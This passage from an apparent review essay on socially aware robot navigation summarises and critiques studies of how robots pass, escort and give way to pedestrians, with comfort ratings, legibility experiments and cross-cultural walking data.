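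Later teams took robots outdoors with real people. At a robotics institute in Barcelona, Ferrer and colleagues had a robot named Tibi walk beside pedestrians in urban areas. Tibi had to infer each person's destination from how they walked. Its movement was based on an extended social force model. Ferrer and colleagues fitted the force between robot and person to more than 80 recorded walks, then adjusted the robot's behaviour using feedback from the people it accompanied. This is one way to avoid setting weights by hand. When Tibi lost track of its companion for a long time, an operator sometimes had to point the person out again.

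In *Adaptive Side-by-side Social Robot Navigation to Approach and Interact with People*, Repiso, Garrell and Sanfeliu programmed Tibi to move in front of or behind its companion to get past an obstacle. If something blocked its side for long, Tibi went around the person to the other side. It compared possible paths by their length, the change of direction, the effort of avoiding others and how well the pair could stay together, which is close to Kirby's method of adding up costs. Repiso and colleagues tested Tibi outdoors with real pedestrians as well as in simulation, and it did much of what Kirby's escort robot had done only in simulation.

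## Does readable motion make robots acceptable? Tests from 2006 to 2026

Kirby tested COMPANION's hallway behaviour in simulation and with people. In a user study described in *Social Robot Navigation*, Grace passed people in a hallway, behaving more socially in some cases than in others. People interpreted its actions according to human social norms and attributed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved.

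These findings bear on the first part of the claim, that following social conventions helps people understand a robot. If people apply human norms to robots, they already know how to interpret one that keeps to the right. But people can also interpret behaviour they did not predict. A walker may decide that a robot is rude after it unexpectedly blocks their path. The personality people see in a robot is also a poor guide to their comfort or trust, since someone may be happy to share a corridor with a robot that seems aloof.

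In *Modeling human-like robot personalities as a key to foster socially aware navigation* (2021), Sorrentino, Khalid and colleagues tried to give a robot different personalities. Twenty people walked past the oncoming robot three times. On the first pass, the robot treated them as a moving obstacle. On the next two, it used a bell-shaped cost around the person, for which the team cited COMPANION. The cost was narrow on the second pass, so the robot came fairly close, which the team called "extrovert". It was wide on the third, so the robot stayed well clear, which they called "introvert".

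Nineteen of the 20 participants noticed some difference, and 14 told all three behaviours apart. Four could not tell the extrovert robot from the one with no social cost, which treated them as an obstacle. Eleven liked the extrovert robot best, five the introvert one and three the one with no social cost. Fourteen said they would trust the robot whichever way it moved. Two would trust all but the version with no social cost, two would trust all but the introvert version, and two would not trust any of them.

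The study is good evidence that people notice how a robot passes them, but much weaker evidence about which way they prefer. Everyone saw the three behaviours in the same order, the robot's top speed differed between behaviours, and the introvert version failed to reach its goal in a quarter of its runs. The questionnaire scores are also inconsistent. The extrovert robot averaged 83.3 across all participants, but 85.6 among the extroverted ones and 89.9 among the rest, which is impossible if those two groups include everyone.

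### How much room people want

Comfort is easier to measure than personality, and Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt had already measured it in Stockholm. In their *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (2006), ten people each walked past a robot six times in a corridor 2.5 metres wide. The robot drove at 0.6 metres per second. When it was six metres from the person, it began to move to its right, with a target gap of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres between them.

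The widest gap scored best, averaging 4.25 out of 5 for comfort, but the differences were not statistically conclusive. The team had expected people to want the robot outside Hall's intimate zone, but could not really test this because all three distances lie inside that zone.

The participants' comments suggest that a visible reaction from the robot mattered as well as the size of the gap. When the robot aimed for a small gap, people had often left that much room already, so it moved over only slightly or drove straight on. One person complained that it was "not reacting to my presence but just going its way". Participants described the widest pass as a clear reaction to them, so they may have felt more at ease because they could see that the robot had noticed them. However, some fast walkers found the larger swerve slow and unnecessary, and one said that the robot was paying him too much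 attention.

There is also weak evidence for the second link, that prediction affects comfort. Two people were frightened on their first pass because they did not know what to expect. The robot always started from the same place and turned right, and at every distance average comfort was higher in the last three passes than in the first three. People may have relaxed because they had learned what the robot would do, or just because it had not hit them.

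Neggers and colleagues measured the comfort of 41 people who stood still while a robot drove past them at 0.35 metres per second, in front, behind or to one side. For 20 of them the robot was Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, and for the other 21 it was a plain transport vehicle. Each person rated 24 passes from 1 to 7.

| Where the robot passed | Average comfort, humanoid | Average comfort, transport vehicle |
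|---|---|---|
| In front | 5.47 | 5.36 |
| Right | 4.94 | 5.05 |
| Left | 4.69 | 4.97 |
| Behind | 4.19 | 4.87 |

Comfort rose with distance along a curve:

comfort = 1 + a × (1 − exp(−d²/2σ²))

Here d is the distance in centimetres between the centres of the person and the robot, a sets how high comfort can rise, and σ sets how quickly it rises with distance. For the humanoid, a was 6.15 in front and 3.92 behind, and σ was 41.5 in front and 35.7 behind. At 70 centimetres, the curve gives a comfort of 5.7 in front and 4.3 behind. The curve for behind the person never rises above 4.9, although Neggers and colleagues tested the humanoid only out to 90 centimetres.

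Kirby's function for personal space has the same bell shape as this formula, so the ratings support its general form. They also support Mateus and colleagues' objection to the small zone it places behind someone standing still. Some participants said they could hear the robot behind them, and even feel the floor vibrate, but could not see where it was going. This fits the idea that people are more comfortable with a robot they can keep track of. However, the participants' only task was to judge the robot, and someone busy with other work might not notice it behind them.

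Neggers and colleagues found no difference in comfort between the left and the right. This fits Francis and colleagues' point that neither side is better in itself. It is only weak evidence against keeping right in corridors, though, because the participants were standing still and did not have to coordinate with the robot.

### Legible motion against predictable motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in experiments at Carnegie Mellon that making a robot's motion easy to read can conflict with making it easy to predict. In the claim behind COMPANION, the two are much the same. For their mathematical models, they assumed that people expect a robot to act rationally, which in the simplest case means taking an efficient path to its goal.

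Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, and the robot is going to pick up the right-hand one. A straight reach is the most predictable motion, because an observer who knows the goal will expect it. But a quarter of the way there, the hand is only 2.5 centimetres to the right of centre. It could still turn to the left-hand cup, and its whole path would be only 1.6 centimetres longer than a direct reach. An observer who does not know the goal cannot yet be sure which cup the robot will pick up.

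If the hand swings out until it is 8 centimetres to the right at the same depth, a path through that point to the left-hand cup would be 6.6 centimetres longer than a direct reach, so the observer can be fairly confident that the robot is reaching for the right-hand one. The motion is now more legible, but it is also less predictable, because the path to the right-hand cup is at least 1.6 centimetres longer than necessary.

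In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that people new to robots could read a robot's goal more easily when its motion was moderately exaggerated. Too much exaggeration confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. A robot that moves over early in a corridor probably faces a similar limit, since a very wide swerve could look like a turn into a side room.

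Forlizzi, who had helped supervise Kirby's thesis, later worked on a study of how differences in a robot's motion affect people working with it. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared legible motion, predictable motion and functional motion, which a robot plans only to reach its goal without a collision. Legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, making the task less efficient and lowering people's opinion of the collaboration.

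In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan reports that predictable and legible motion also raised ratings such as trust and comfort. This is the most direct support for the second link, because changing the robot's motion changed how people felt about it. It supports the first link less, because the legible paths came from a formula for how observers infer a goal, and the robot did not have to copy any human custom.

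The result may not fully apply to people passing a robot in a corridor. A partner in a shared task must know the robot's next move and has good reason to watch it. A passer-by needs to know only which side the robot will take, and may be looking at a phone. Goyal and colleagues found in 2026 that distraction changes the effects of legible motion.

### When cost zones make a robot look confused

The cost that COMPANION puts around people can make a robot's motion harder to read. Kruse, Kirsch and colleagues explain why in *Evaluating Directional Cost Models in Navigation* (2014). When a person walks across the robot's path, the high-cost zone moves with them, and the planner keeps computing new routes around it. The robot may start to swerve one way, stall, and then turn back to go behind the person. It looks indecisive, even though each route was sensible when the planner chose it.

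Better prediction would help, but people often do things nobody could predict, especially when reacting to the robot. Kruse and colleagues instead removed the penalty for routes through a person's personal space when the robot and the person were only going to cross paths, and kept it when they might meet head-on. At crossings, the robot drove straight towards its goal and slowed down to let the person pass. A separate program set the robot's speed to keep them at least 1.3 metres apart, as far as it could predict.

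Seventeen people tested both methods by walking across the path of a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms. They rated each of 170 runs from 1 (clear, or comfortable) to 5 (confusing, or uncomfortable).

| What people rated | Robot changed its route | Robot changed its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 2.68 | 1.52 |
| Discomfort | 2.87 | 1.50 |

When the robot turned, two people thought it was trying to follow or join them, and three thought it was trying to cut them off. People made similar mistakes in Scales and colleagues' test when the robot tried to walk beside them. Some participants also feared the robot was about to set off if it sped up even slightly while waiting.

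People tended to feel more comfortable in the runs they found clearer, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. This supports the second link, but they may have felt more comfortable because the robot gave way, rather than because they understood it better. The robot always let the person go first when it changed its speed, but when it changed its route, the person let the robot go first in 20 of 80 runs, and some participants thought it should have stopped for them. The analysis also treated the 170 runs as independent, although they came from only 17 people, so the result is less certain than its very small p-values suggest.

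The objection is strongest where people cross the robot's path at right angles, the only case Kruse and colleagues tested. When a robot meets someone head-on in a corridor, slowing down is not enough, because the robot would still be in the way. COMPANION also has a cost for turning, which should discourage some of the swerving. But its cost for departing from the usual speed discourages the slowing down that Kruse and colleagues' participants liked. A designer who wants the robot to wait for people at crossings would have to lower the weight on that cost.

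### Keeping right in two countries

*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) compares 145 encounters in a university hallway in the United States with 100 on a campus pavement in Israel to see how much walking conventions vary between countries. Local helpers, rather than a robot, walked towards oncoming pedestrians and stepped left or right when they were about a metre away. The researchers counted how often the two people bumped into each other, brushed past or had to dodge abruptly, so they measured coordination rather than comfort.

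In the United States, 46% of encounters went wrong in one of these ways when the helper stepped left, compared with 31% when the helper stepped right, a difference of about ten encounters. In Israel, stepping right did not help. The two people bumped into each other in 35% of encounters when the helper stepped left and 40% when the helper stepped right. Drivers keep to the right in both countries, so driving rules do not reliably predict how people walk.

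The helpers also varied where they looked. In the American tests, 25% of encounters went wrong when helpers looked where they were going, and 48% when they looked the opposite way. In Israel, the same change raised bumps from 23% to 54%. A cue that shows where someone is heading may therefore transfer between cultures better than a rule about which side to take. This favours making a robot's direction obvious as well as having it take the side customary in each country.

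The comparison is rough because a hallway and a pavement differ in more than the culture of the people using them, and each country had its own helpers. The published figures for milder conflicts in Israel are also unreliable. One half of the table implies about 49 trouble-free encounters out of 100, and the other half implies about 18 for the same encounters. The figures for outright bumps match.

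### Robots on the pavement

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes and involved people who had agreed to take part, but delivery robots now meet people who have not agreed to encounter them. In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 encounters between pedestrians and delivery robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven pedestrians veered, five slowed down or stopped, and nine did neither. Pedestrians tended to veer further on narrow pavements.

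Marohn calls the study preliminary, and 25 encounters are too few to separate the effects of crowding, speed and pavement width. The study also measures only what people did, so it can't show whether someone who stepped aside was nervous, polite or used to walking around things.

Zhou (2025) combined observation with interviews in *Perceived Appropriateness*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology. In the summer of 2022, Zhou's team drove a low, four-wheeled robot around a former navy base in Amsterdam that is now open to the public. An operator steered it by remote control at 1 metre per second and made it ignore people, except for an emergency stop when someone was within half a metre of its front. The team recorded 427 encounters in which the robot and a person would have collided if neither had given way.

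People gave way in all but 13 of them. Judged by people's behaviour alone, the robot did very well, and the observers thought people moved partly because it did not react. The team also held 32 interviews, with 60 people, straight after an encounter, and these were more mixed. Most people were positive about meeting the robot, and in only five interviews did anyone mention discomfort at first. But in 11 interviews someone clearly wanted the robot to change its behaviour, in seven nobody did, and the other 14 fell in between. People were more likely to want a change after meeting the robot on a narrow street.

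This counts against the idea that predictable motion is enough. A robot that keeps to its path and never gives way is about as predictable as a robot can be, at least to anyone who has watched it for a while, yet many people still thought it should behave differently. They could also find the robot interesting, feel no discomfort and get out of its way while thinking that it should have moved. Measuring only one of these reactions would have given a misleading idea of whether they accepted the robot.

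Even the distance people keep from a robot is hard to interpret. People who felt strongly that the robot should change often passed very close to it, after watching it for longer. A researcher who took a close pass as a sign of ease would have been wrong about these people. The pattern comes from a small number of interviews, and Zhou presents it as a direction for further work.

Zhou then ran a controlled experiment in which 30 people met a robot in narrow passages, and trained software to estimate how appropriate they found its behaviour. The software was right 63% of the time without information about people's emotions and attention, 68% with estimates of these from other software, and 79% with the participants' own reports. A robot that judges from people's movements whether they accept it will therefore often be wrong.

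In another study, Zhou asked people what a robot should do after it has behaved badly in a narrow space. Whatever it had done wrong, they strongly preferred it to move aside and stop. A robot that does this is easy to read, but it has also given way, as the PR2 did when it slowed down for people. To find out whether people care about the readable motion or the giving way, an experimenter would need to compare a robot that clearly signals it is going first with one that gives way without warning.
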